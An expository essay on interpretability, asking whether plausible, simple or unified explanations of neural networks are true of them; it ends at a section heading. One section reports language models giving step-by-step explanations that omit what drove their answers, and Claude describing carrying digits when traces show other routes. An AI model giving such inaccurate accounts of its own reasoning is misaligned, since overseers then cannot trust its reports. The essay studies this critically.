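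| Measure | Fully trained | Handicapped |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score for descriptions of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from individual features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Some of the handicaps were mild. One version let each feature's direction move as long as its cosine similarity to the random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more, which permits a turn of about 37 degrees and leaves considerable room for learning. The last row is still troubling for anyone who relies on tests, because it measures the effects of interventions. If nearly random features pass an intervention test as often as fully trained ones, passing it is weak evidence that the trained features are the model's own.

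### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals seemed to predict what the photographs showed. The researchers had deliberately made many comparisons without correcting for those that would succeed by chance.

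*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT, a 2018 language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones. The input was 300 sentences from film reviews. For each layer, the analysis found the directions along which the activations varied most, then correlated the activations along each direction with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations were statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

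A standard correction for multiple comparisons would probably remove these findings. If an analyst computes 240 correlations in data that contain no real relationship, about 12 will be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each correlation would have to be significant at about the 0.02 per cent level. The correlations in the random BERT were individually weak and would probably not meet that threshold.

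The demonstration also included a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. The probe predicted the sentiment of reviews from the random network's activations better than guessing would. It could do this because negative reviews contain words like "terrible" more often than positive ones do, and enough of that difference survives the random layers for a probe to use. Correcting for multiple comparisons does not help, because the probe's success is not a fluke and the error is concluding from it that the network computed the sentiment.

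The remedy is to compare the probe's accuracy on the trained model with its accuracy on random copies of the model, instead of with guessing. If *k* out of 100 random copies do at least as well as the trained model, the *p*-value is (1 + *k*) ÷ 101, which is significant at the 5 per cent level only if *k* is 4 or less. In a larger experiment with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random copies.

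Other findings held up in the comparison. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, still did better on BERT's middle layers than on those of the random copies. Another probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. It accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation using only the model's initial numbers for each word, and about 38 per cent after those numbers had passed through random layers. The probe did clearly better on the trained model's final layers than on the random ones, which suggests that those layers had learned something about geography during training.

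Most readers would find the claim "BERT represents sentiment" convincing, and it agrees with what researchers know, since trained language models can classify reviews. The demonstration therefore bears on both kinds of plausibility. It is a warning especially about fit with background knowledge, which is one part of conceptual plausibility, because that fit can make an analyst less inclined to look for a control.

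### One neuron, three meanings

Explanations of trained networks can be wrong because researchers look at too narrow a range of inputs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied what individual neurons in BERT's last layer responded to. They ran the trained model on about 625,000 sentences from four collections and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated a neuron most.

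Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences described historical events and began with dates. In the top sentences from novels, characters took things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Someone who had seen only the Quora sentences would have had a simple, well-supported explanation and no reason to doubt it.

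Two people looked for such patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for 25 neurons, but in only 14 per cent of 29 random sets. They also found patterns in 82 per cent of the sets for 33 random directions (arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons). On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

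Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings have similar activations, so the ten that lie farthest in any direction tend to be close together and have something in common. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the farthest sentences differ from one collection to the next. A third cause is error by the people looking for patterns. Some meanings may still be real. In the novels, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased for 27 per cent of the word-neuron pairs examined. This happened in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages for only 7.4 per cent of pairs.

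The song explanation was conceptually plausible and appealed to readers. One neuron standing for one concept is a very simple hypothesis, and researchers had already found neurons in image networks that seemed to work this way. The explanation lacked scope because it covered only one collection, but nobody could have discovered this without running the model on the others.

### A direction that the model may not use

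Interventions can produce an illusion too. The patches discussed earlier replaced a whole activation, but researchers can also change an activation along a single direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a patch can make a model behave as if the direction stored a certain fact, even when the model does not normally use the direction that way.

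They illustrate this with a small network that copies its input. Given *x*, it computes the three numbers (*x*, 0, *x*), then outputs twice the second plus the third. The first number never affects the output, and the second would but is always 0. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and patches in the value from a run on 5 along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally. The sum of those numbers must rise from 1 to 5, so the patch adds 2 to each and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as the researcher would expect if that direction carried the input. In normal operation, however, the output comes entirely from the third number.

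Makelov and colleagues found what they take to be the same effect in GPT-2 when it completes sentences about Mary and John. They searched automatically for a direction that would switch the model's information about which name came first. They did this in the eighth MLP layer, which processes each word separately, and in the residual stream, the main channel carrying information between layers. The table gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name, where 100 per cent would leave it with no preference on average.

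| Target of the patch | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, but patching the entire layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. If GPT-2 normally relied on this layer to pass on the order of the names, replacing everything in the layer should have weakened that preference. In the residual stream, patching one direction had a similar effect to patching the whole activation, and Makelov and colleagues conclude that the residual stream direction is a faithful explanation.

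Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and show that a good explanation also fails one of the proposed checks. In the tiny network, the third number does carry the input. But if a researcher removes the part of its direction that cannot affect the output, as in the second row of the table, the patch loses 80 per cent of its effect and the output is 1.8 instead of 5. They also interpret the 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything, since their own studies routinely give much higher figures, such as 85 per cent. And they object to measuring preferences, because a model whose confidence in the right name falls from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent has lost about half its preference without changing its answer.

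Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the complaint about preferences, arguing that several parts of GPT-2 contribute to the same signal, so one part that consistently removes nearly half the preference is important even if it seldom changes the answer on its own. They concede that in the tiny network, the distinction between used and unused directions depends on the choice of coordinates.

Wu and colleagues are right that removing part of a direction is an unreliable check by itself, but their objection does not affect the comparison with the whole layer. That comparison is better evidence that GPT-2 does not ordinarily use the MLP layer for this purpose. It is not conclusive, because the layer might contain two directions that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel each other out, though Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely. The disagreement is partly about what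 an explanation should describe. A successful patch shows that changing a direction can control the output, which Wu and colleagues regard as a genuine discovery about the network, but it does not show whether the model uses that direction when nobody intervenes.

The case bears mainly on conceptual plausibility. Storing a yes-or-no fact along one direction is about as simple as a mechanism can be, and many researchers think networks store features this way. But some background knowledge counted against the explanation. Wang and colleagues had already intervened on the same model and found no significant contribution from that layer, so a researcher who considered all the available knowledge would have been suspicious.

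### Reasoning in words

Language models can explain their own answers, often by writing out their reasoning step by step before answering. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that training makes these explanations plausible, because models learn from human writing and developers then adjust them to produce answers people like.

Agarwal and colleagues describe 2023 experiments in which Turpin and colleagues changed a feature of the question that should not matter. In one, the correct option always came first in the worked examples before a multiple-choice question. This steered models towards wrong answers, and their explanations changed to fit. In another example, the model was asked whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence. When option B was "plausible", the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football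 and that a player as skilful as Silva could take one. When the experimenters swapped the options, it chose B again, now "implausible", and explained that midfielders do not usually take throws.

The two questions differed only in the order of the options, so the order must have changed the answer. The remarks about football may have had some influence, but neither explanation mentions the order. A reader who saw only one of the explanations could not have noticed the omission.

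Unlike a heat map, written reasoning can be part of the computation it describes, because a model that reasons before answering processes its own words as it continues. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes, as Agarwal and colleagues report. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning to reach it. This evidence is imperfect because the model might have a second way to reach the same answer, just as GPT-2 has spare heads for copying names. If the answer changes, the model used the text, but the text could still leave out something else the model used. Agarwal and colleagues say there is no agreed measure of how faithful such explanations are.

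The football example shows that an explanation can be plausible to readers but false of the model. It is much weaker evidence against conceptual plausibility, because the reasons sound right only to someone who knows about football. Someone who knows that language models are sensitive to the order of options has grounds to doubt both explanations before testing either.

### Whether people can tell the difference

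A convincing false explanation would do less harm if readers could recognise it. In a master's thesis at LUT University in Finland, *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) asked eight people to judge 100 of BERT's decisions about whether a text was hate speech. Each decision appeared in four forms: with no explanation, with one a GPT model wrote independently, with one it wrote after seeing BERT's label, and with one it wrote using both the label and SHAP scores for the importance of each word. Participants rated plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness from 1 to 5, giving 9,600 ratings.

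Participants rated the written explanations higher than the bare label on all three scales. When BERT's decision was wrong, their trust was still 96 to 98 per cent as high as when it was correct. Their ratings of faithfulness did not correlate significantly with the thesis's own measure of it, and all the correlations were below 0.03. Adding the SHAP scores raised the faithfulness ratings by about 0.17 points but did not make them more accurate by that measure.

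Aziz counted an explanation as faithful if it matched the words that human annotators had marked as the reasons for a label. BERT may have relied on other words, which is Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human reference answers. The near-zero correlations therefore show that the participants' ratings did not follow the annotators' reasons, but not whether the ratings followed BERT's. This does not support the conclusion that people cannot recognise a faithful explanation. With only eight participants, even the result about the annotators' reasons may not apply to other people.

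The finding about trust is more worrying, and it does not depend on this measure. Participants could in principle have judged from the text whether a decision was wrong, yet their trust hardly changed. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Si and colleagues in which people relied too much on written explanations, even incorrect ones. But trusting a wrong decision is a different mistake from believing a false account of how the model reached it, because an explanation of a wrong decision can still be faithful.

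A proper test of people's judgement needs a model whose steps the experimenters already know. They could build the shop's classifier and show people two explanations, one saying that it relies on the review's length and the other that it relies on the word "terrible". Participants who could run the classifier on reviews they chose might find out which explanation is true, but they would then be testing the explanations against the model.

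### Why these failures do not give a failure rate

A single clear counterexample refutes the claim that an explanation must be faithful if it looks right, and several of these experiments provide one. The proportion of convincing explanations that are false is much harder to estimate.

Experiments on random networks measure how often an explanation looks convincing when the network has learned nothing. Someone reading an explanation of a trained network needs to know how often convincing explanations are false, which also depends on how many of the method's explanations are true. Suppose that 90 per cent of true explanations and 80 per cent of false ones look convincing. If nine in ten of the method's explanations are true, about 9 per cent of the convincing ones are false. If only one in ten is true, about 89 per cent of the convincing ones are false. An experiment that measured the 80 per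 cent figure exactly would be compatible with either result.

The choice of cases is another obstacle. Makelov and colleagues searched in a layer where they already suspected an illusion could occur, and Turpin and colleagues changed questions in ways likely to mislead a model. Choosing cases this way is a sensible way to test whether a failure is possible, but they are not a random sample of the explanations people accept. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose neurons at random, but only 25, all from one layer of one model.

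Even a well-measured rate of false explanations may not apply in other settings. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the most successful type of autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of the features when all were equally common, but 43 per cent when they were not. Another type recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features even when all were equally common. A general figure would have to average over methods, models and tasks, so a researcher could learn little from it about a particular explanation. It would be more useful to take a random sample of the explanations that one method produces for one kind of model, and check each against a model whose steps the experimenters know.

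## Are simple and unified explanations more likely to be true of a neural network?

The general arguments for simplicity support the strong thesis only if training tends to produce mechanisms that are simple to describe. Two claims by Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closest to supplying this premise.

### What networks would have to be like

The Explanatory View Hypothesis holds that a neural network contains implicit explanations of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract and understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for it on the grounds that networks generalise, meaning that they do well on inputs outside their training data. To generalise, a network has to exploit regularities, which make data compressible. Recording a pendulum's position at 1,000 moments takes 1,000 numbers, but an equation and the starting conditions can reproduce them all. Training data contain regularities like this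 because the world does, and a network that generalises must have captured some of them in its internal structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal account of that structure the network's ur-explanation.

This is a good argument that a network contains something to explain. But an account can be much shorter than the data and still be very long. A network might replace ten trillion bits of text with a method that takes ten billion bits to state, and any short explanation of the whole method would leave out nearly all of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb.

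Their other claim is the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence in a certain class, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for later work to define. In its weak form, humans can understand most of it. The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which nobody could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture that interpretability depends on, and offer no argument that it is true.

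Even the strong form would not show that simple explanations are usually true, because it allows people unlimited time, notebooks and other aids. Someone with a notebook can understand a method that consists of 3,000 separate rules. A network could therefore be fully understandable without having a simple explanation.

### What training prefers

The training procedure may provide better evidence. Image networks are flexible enough to memorise shuffled labels, as they did in the earlier test of heat maps. Zhang and colleagues found in 2017 that networks this flexible still did well on new images after training on the correct labels, a result discussed in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026). Many functions fit the correct labels perfectly, including some that would fail on new images, so training must somehow favour the ones that work. A common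 proposal is that it favours simple functions, though researchers differ on whether "simple" means smooth functions, small weights or low Kolmogorov complexity.

If training favours simple functions, a defender of explanatory virtues could argue that a simple explanation of a trained network is probably true, though the simplicity that training favours can differ from what an analyst would call simple. The clearest results are for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. When such a model has at least as many weights as training examples, the standard training method finds the solution whose squared weights have the smallest sum.

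Suppose the only training example has two inputs, both 1, and a correct output of 2. The weights (2, 0) and (1, 1) both fit it. Starting from zero, training arrives at (1, 1), whose squares add up to 2, compared with 4 for (2, 0). An analyst who counts parts would call (2, 0) simpler because it uses only one input. The smaller sum of squares can reasonably be called simplicity too, so training does reach a simple solution, but an analyst who relied on parsimony would still choose the wrong explanation.

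Sterkenburg and colleagues criticise a different step, the use of simplicity to explain why networks generalise. Classical learning theory has a theorem linking simplicity to generalisation, but it requires the class of models to be simple, not the individual models in it. If the class is too inflexible to fit arbitrary data, a model from it that does well on enough training examples will probably do about equally well on new ones. A class of ten extremely complicated models gets the same kind of guarantee as a class of ten simple ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual models. Some bounds do apply to individual networks, but they are tight only when the networks that fit the data are compressible in the right way, which is an assumption about the problem that the theorem does not prove.

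A defender therefore cannot argue that because a network works on new data, it must have learned something simple. But the lack of a proof is not evidence that networks learn complicated functions. Training's bias toward simple functions may also vary in strength. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Teney and colleagues, who trace this bias to a common design choice in networks and argue that it suits images but not tables of data. If that is right, a researcher would need to know a network's design before relying on the bias.

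### Simple functions and simple mechanisms

A function pairs inputs with outputs, and a mechanism is how a network gets from one to the other. Adding two numbers below 100 is a simple function, but a network could compute it by storing all 10,000 answers, by adding digits and carrying, or in some other way, and the outputs would be the same. Even if training always produced the simplest function, we could not infer from this which mechanism the network uses.

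The best evidence for simple mechanisms comes from small networks that researchers trained on a single task. The networks that learned modular addition, mentioned earlier, represent numbers as positions on circles and add by rotation. Trigonometry makes this possible with a few multiplications, because

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

One formula thus covers every pair of numbers, so the networks don't need to store anything for each pair. These networks show that training can produce a compact and unified method. But researchers chose the task from among those with a neat solution, and the networks had nothing else to learn. A language model has to learn arithmetic along with everything else in its training text.

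### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 and found two parallel routes. On the approximate route, features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the exact route, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the correct answer.

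When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it replied that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer again within this conversation and found the same two routes as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because a model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, but learns to add by a separate process.

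The school method has nearly every theoretical virtue. It is short and exact, works for numbers of any length, and predicts every correct answer. Most people would also expect it. This makes it a clearer counterexample than the football explanations, which were persuasive but not especially simple or unified. Still, Lindsey and colleagues' account is not very complicated. It has two routes instead of one procedure, and the exact route uses a memorised table of single-digit sums, as people do. The case is a strong reason not to assume that the simplest explanation is true, but only a weak reason to doubt that the true one is fairly simple.

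It also provides some evidence for unification. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in many texts that contain no explicit sum. In one, Claude predicted the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. An explanation that treated each of these tasks separately would have missed the feature they share.

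### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Other language models seem to have a less tidy mechanism. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that four openly available models do arithmetic neither with a general algorithm nor by memorising answers. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce correct answers, and most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 slightly raises the score for the correct answer, 158. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. The model produces its answer by adding up many of these small contributions, without a single rule that determines the result.

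Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to patterns of this kind. They then disabled all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on questions that fitted the pattern fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and it generally fell less on other questions. They concede that they defined the types of pattern themselves, so these types may partly reflect how people think about numbers.

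A strong preference for short explanations would have been badly misleading here. Suppose each neuron's rule takes 20 bits to state and the school method takes 1,000. The roughly 2,900 rules would take about 58,000 bits, so a prior that halves with each bit would favour the school method by 2⁵⁷⁰⁰⁰ to 1. Correct answers would not reduce these odds, because both explanations predict them, so only the model's mistakes or evidence from inside it could.

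Later studies found more order among such neurons. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same problems as bare sums, word problems and Python code, and found a compact set of neurons that mattered in all three forms. When a model solved a problem in one form but not another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one usually corrected the answer, and did so more than 97 per cent of the time for addition and subtraction. The models may use many rules, but they do not have a separate set for each form.

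Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. If a model is computing 347 + 231 = 578, copying in the units group's activity from 261 + 512 = 773 should change the answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the predicted sum 51 per cent of the time for units, 33 per cent for tens and 68.5 per cent for hundreds. Handling digits separately is closer to the school method than a loose collection of rules is, but the main experiments used only sums without carrying. A model may also use both rules of thumb and exact computation, as *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes for a related task.

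### Six months after August

Researchers had good reasons to expect a neat mechanism for questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Language models represent the months in a circle, and small networks do modular addition by rotation. On a circle of 12 months, each month takes up 30 degrees. August is at 240 degrees, and adding 180 degrees for six months gives 420, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of February.

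*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) calls this a natural hypothesis and shows that it is false of Llama-3.1-8B. The model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, using the same neurons as for ordinary sums, and later layers convert 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from questions about months into ordinary sums, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases. Questions with the same answer but different totals, such as 3 and 15 for March, led to different numbers, which would be hard to explain if the model had gone directly to the month.

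Addition depended mostly on just 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in their layer. Disabling them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while disabling all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent.

Simplicity and unity favoured different explanations in this case. Rotation by months is simpler if only months need explaining. The correct account is more unified, because one mechanism covers months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the company where many of the researchers work, suggests that the network shares a mechanism because it has a limited number of parameters, so training rewards using the same ones for related tasks.

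This reason to expect unity across tasks does not depend on what people find elegant, and the findings about Claude and the three Llama models fit it. It also supports Ayonrinde and Jaburi's recommendation that researchers pursue unification. But the evidence comes from a few studies of one subject, and Feucht and colleagues warn that their mechanism may not exist in other models. Goodfire also calls the evidence incomplete, because the researchers had to enlarge the circular representations to many times their natural size to control the model's answers.

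### The best of a bad lot

In 1989, Bas van Fraassen objected that inference to the best explanation can only rank the explanations people have thought of, so the winner may be the best of a bad lot. For example, Nikankin and colleagues first asked whether a model used a general algorithm or memorised answers, and concluded that both possibilities were wrong. If they are right, choosing the simpler possibility would still have given a false explanation.

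Suppose researchers think there is a 60 per cent chance that their list contains the true explanation, and that its virtues favour one explanation over all the others on the list by 1,000 to 1. The probability of that explanation is

0.6 × (1,000 ÷ 1,001) ≈ 0.599

Even an advantage of a million to one would leave the probability below 0.6. To become more confident, the researchers need a reason to think the list is complete.

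Lipton replied that van Fraassen cannot easily accept that scientists rank theories well while doubting that they think of true ones. Scientists rank theories using background beliefs, many of which are theories they chose from earlier sets of candidates. If those sets had usually lacked a true theory, the background beliefs would be mostly false and the rankings would be unreliable too. This is a good reply for a mature science, but interpretability has far fewer established beliefs about mechanisms, so we cannot yet assume that its researchers rank explanations well.

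Researchers can always add one true explanation to a list of candidates, the complete record of the network's arithmetic, but it is so long that a ranking by simplicity would put it last. Tests are more useful than such a ranking when all the short explanations are false, because every one of them can fail, and researchers then know to look for others.

### Understanding and likelihood

Lipton distinguishes the loveliest explanation, which would give the most understanding if true, from the likeliest one. Carrying digits would be a lovelier explanation of Claude's addition than two parallel routes, because it would show why the method works for numbers of any length. But a mechanism's likelihood depends on how often training produces it, and training does not normally reward a network for being easy to understand. Engineers can change this, as the designers of Steerling-8B did by training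 it on labelled concepts.

A defender can reply that people's sense of what makes a good explanation improves with experience. For example, interpretability researchers have learned to treat circular representations as plausible. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) proposed that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add by manipulating it. Goodfire says its researchers would not have found Llama's addition mechanism without earlier work on such representations.

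The reply is right about how people discover explanations, but it only weakly supports the strong thesis. The relevant experience comes largely from explanations that researchers have tested, so a trained sense of loveliness depends on measured faithfulness in other cases. That sense is also fallible, since the same knowledge about circles made rotation by months seem natural.

### Changing the language

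A change of language can erase the ten-bit advantage from the earlier calculation, and with it the odds of 1,024 to 1. Nelson Goodman's word "grue" is the standard example. An object is grue if someone observes it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody observes it before then and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, and "all emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green". Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, discusses a more extreme trick, which is to define a symbol Ξ so that an entire theory becomes Ξ = 0, about as short as a theory can be.

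Whether a mechanism looks like many rules or one method depends partly on the vocabulary used to describe it, and this already affects explanations of arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues would describe a neuron that responds to even sums as one rule among thousands. Feucht and colleagues would describe it as part of a circle with period 2, and they need only six periods to describe all 28 of their neurons. The two accounts are not simply translations of each other, because the studies examined different versions of Llama and did not select the same neurons.

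Scorzato's solution is to allow only languages whose basic quantities people can measure directly, with a value and a margin of error. This rule excludes Ξ, because a realistic theory written as Ξ = 0 generally provides no direct way to measure Ξ. It is less clear what the rule would exclude inside a neural network, where a computer can exactly calculate even very artificial combinations of activations.

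Another reply is that changing the language has a limited effect. Suppose a 50-bit dictionary can translate between two languages in either direction. Translation then adds at most about 50 bits to any explanation, so it can reverse a 10-bit advantage but not the 470-bit advantage that the earlier rule for 500 labels had over a list of them. A language with one symbol for the whole list would remove that advantage, but its dictionary would have to contain the list, which takes about 500 bits.

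This reply works for large differences in simplicity, but not for the small ones that often separate rival mechanisms, such as counting words and counting letters. It also does not show that shorter explanations are more probable in any of these languages. To show that, a researcher needs a language in which the mechanisms that training tends to produce have short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a similar point about generalisation, where the choice of language is part of the assumption that simple models do well. To find such a language, researchers would have to test explanations of many trained networks to learn which mechanisms training produces.

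## What decides between explanations that pass the same tests?

In 2023, two research teams studied the same kind of small neural network and tested their explanations of it by interfering with its parts. Each team thought the tests had confirmed its explanation, but the two explanations were incompatible. Anyone who requires measured faithfulness needs a way to choose between such explanations, and theoretical virtues might provide one.

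### Two accounts of one network

The networks had learned to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of objects. Given two permutations, a network has to output the single permutation that has the same effect as carrying out both in turn. Suppose three cards lie in the order ABC. If the first permutation swaps the cards in positions 1 and 2, and the second swaps those in positions 2 and 3, the order changes from ABC to BAC and then to BCA, so the right answer is the permutation that turns ABC into BCA. The permutations of a given number of objects form a mathematical group. Both teams studied networks trained on five objects, which have 120 permutations and 14,400 ordered pairs of them.

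In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices to get the matrix of the combined permutation. For each possible answer, it then multiplies this product by the matrix that would undo that answer and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is greatest for the correct answer, because undoing it puts every card back in its place. With the simplest 3 × 3 matrices, the total is the number of cards that an answer puts in the right position: 3 for the correct answer, 1 for three of the others and 0 for the remaining two.

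Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They concluded that its neurons check where individual objects end up. Suppose the first permutation moves card A to position *k*, and the second moves whatever is in position *m* to position 1. Card A then ends up in position 1 only if *k* = *m*. A neuron can check this by adding *k* from the first permutation to −*m* from the second. It outputs only positive totals, so it responds when *k* is larger. Another neuron computes *m* − *k* and responds when *m* is larger. If either responds, *k* and *m* differ, and the network can rule out every answer that puts A in position 1. Nine such checks, one for each card and position, leave only the correct answer. The permutations that put A in position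 1 form a coset, which gives the coset account its name.

The network's outputs cannot settle the dispute. Chughtai and colleagues found that two kinds of matrix accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's scores for possible answers. But on the coset account, the network in effect counts the cosets an answer shares with the correct one. With three cards, this count is again 3, 1 or 0. Stander and colleagues prove that the two quantities are also correlated in the networks they studied.

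Evidence from inside the network seemed to favour the coset account. Almost every neuron gave nearly the same value to all the permutations in a coset, which the matrix account does not predict. Stander and colleagues also intervened on 128 networks in several ways and saw the effects they expected.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated these interventions on networks trained instead on addition modulo 53, where totals start again from 0 after 52. Because 53 is prime, this group has no cosets of the kind the coset explanation needs, so that explanation must be false for these networks. The table gives the average accuracy after each intervention.

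| Intervention | Networks trained on permutations | Networks that cannot use cosets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the values stored for the first and second inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the values for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign for one input only | 0% | 0% |
| Let neurons pass on negative totals as positive ones | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that tends to raise the totals | 88% | 49.80% |
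| Add noise that tends to lower the totals | 98% | 83.17% |

The interventions had the same pattern of effects on both kinds of network, so the coset account would probably have passed these tests even if it were false. By Bayes' rule, passing them therefore adds little to its probability, although failing them would have been much more informative.

### From an explanation to a guarantee

Wu and colleagues also found structure that both teams had missed. With three cards, it can be pictured as an equilateral triangle with A, B and C at its corners. Each of the six permutations rotates the triangle, reflects it or leaves it unchanged. Chughtai's team had noticed the small matrices that describe these movements, and Stander's team had noticed the cosets, which are the sets of movements that carry a given corner to a given place. For five objects, the networks often use five evenly spaced points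 in four dimensions. Both teams had correctly described individual neurons, but neither had worked out exactly how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

The new explanation also accounts for a puzzling result from Chughtai's team, who had found that networks learned one kind of matrix much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues point out that the more common kind needs only 5 points, and so at least 25 neurons to cover every pair of points, while the rarer kind needs 10 points and at least 100 neurons.

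They tested their explanation by turning it into a compact proof, a short calculation that guarantees a minimum accuracy for the network. A program takes the network's weights and the explanation, and then

1. builds an idealised network that does exactly what the explanation describes;
2. calculates how strongly the idealised network prefers the correct answer to any other;
3. uses the weights of both networks to limit how much their scores can differ;
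4. counts the pairs of permutations for which the preference is larger than this difference.

Suppose the idealised network prefers the correct answer by 5 points. If the difference between the networks can change that margin by at most 3 points, the real network must also answer correctly. If it could change the margin by 6, the program guarantees nothing for that pair. A false explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but cannot make it untrue.

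A proof scores well if it is short and its guarantee is tight, meaning close to the network's real accuracy. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives an exact guarantee without any explanation, but the work grows with the cube of the number of permutations. A guarantee of at least 0 per cent accuracy takes no work but is useless. A good explanation gives a tight guarantee with less work than trying every pair. The idealised network of Wu and colleagues treats all pairs alike, so the program can check it with a single run, and the total work grows only with the square of the number of permutations.

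They applied the method to 100 networks. Trying every pair took 2.20 seconds on average, and using their explanation took 0.75. The average guarantee was 50.4 per cent, but about half the networks had guarantees close to 100 per cent and most of the rest had 0. They examined the failures and found that many of these networks did not match the explanation. Some, for example, lacked neurons for certain pairs of points. The coset account gave a guarantee of 0 per cent for every network, and they could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either, which does not specify how the neurons multiply the matrices.

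A guarantee of 0 does not refute the coset account, because the program uses the worst case for everything an explanation leaves unspecified, and a better proof might give a higher guarantee. A tight guarantee is strong evidence that an explanation captures what makes the network accurate, but the method does not rule out a different explanation that gives an equally short and tight proof.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this dispute to show why researchers need explicit criteria for choosing between explanations. Before anyone wrote a proof, researchers applying the usual virtues would probably have favoured the matrix account, because it has three steps, applies to every finite group, and includes the rotation method for modular addition as a special case. But it left out the hardest part of the computation. The explanation that did best is more unified in another sense, because it accounts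 for what both teams saw. Simplicity counts in compact proofs, but only after the explanation is compared with the network's weights, so the success of these proofs does not support relying on simplicity alone.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

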